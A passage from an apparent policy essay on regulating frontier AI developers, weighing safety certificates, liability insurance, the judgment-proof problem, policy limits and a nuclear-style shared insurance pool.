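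The conditions for benefiting the community are therefore narrower than those for winning users, so a safety certificate's popularity doesn't prove that it prevents harm. The model is of little help in deciding which developers a government should audit, because in it the AI system audits itself, without a regulator or outside auditor.

### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to audit only its risky clients. For example, it would insist on a $3 million audit that halves the chance of a $1 billion accident if that chance is 1% a year, but not if it is 0.1%. The government then does not have to estimate the risk or decide which developers are dangerous.

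Insurance can regulate developers only if they are liable for the harm they cause, since otherwise they have little to insure against. Ball's legal protection would remove part of that liability, so adopting it would weaken insurance as a way of regulating misuse. Insurance policies must also cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues, who note that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude these risks, want governments to decide on the requests quickly and to require explicit AI cover from the frontier developers they buy from.

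Insurers also have to be able to price the risk, which is hard without past claims for AI catastrophes. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, and even some local governments, could not afford cover or could not get it. If a law required AI developers to be insured and no insurer would accept them, the requirement would amount to a ban.

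If insurance is voluntary, a small, reckless developer would probably go without it. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to take care or buy full insurance.

Even compulsory insurance does little about harm beyond the policy's limit. Suppose an accident that would do $100 billion of damage has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. Halving that chance would save society an average of $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000. The insurer would therefore not pay for a $3 million audit that halved the chance, even though the audit would be well worth its price to society.

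The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem through a shared pool. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, reactor operators must buy private insurance and also contribute after a large accident at any operator's reactor, which gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others operate. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, but a handful of companies could cover only a small fraction of the cost of a pandemic.
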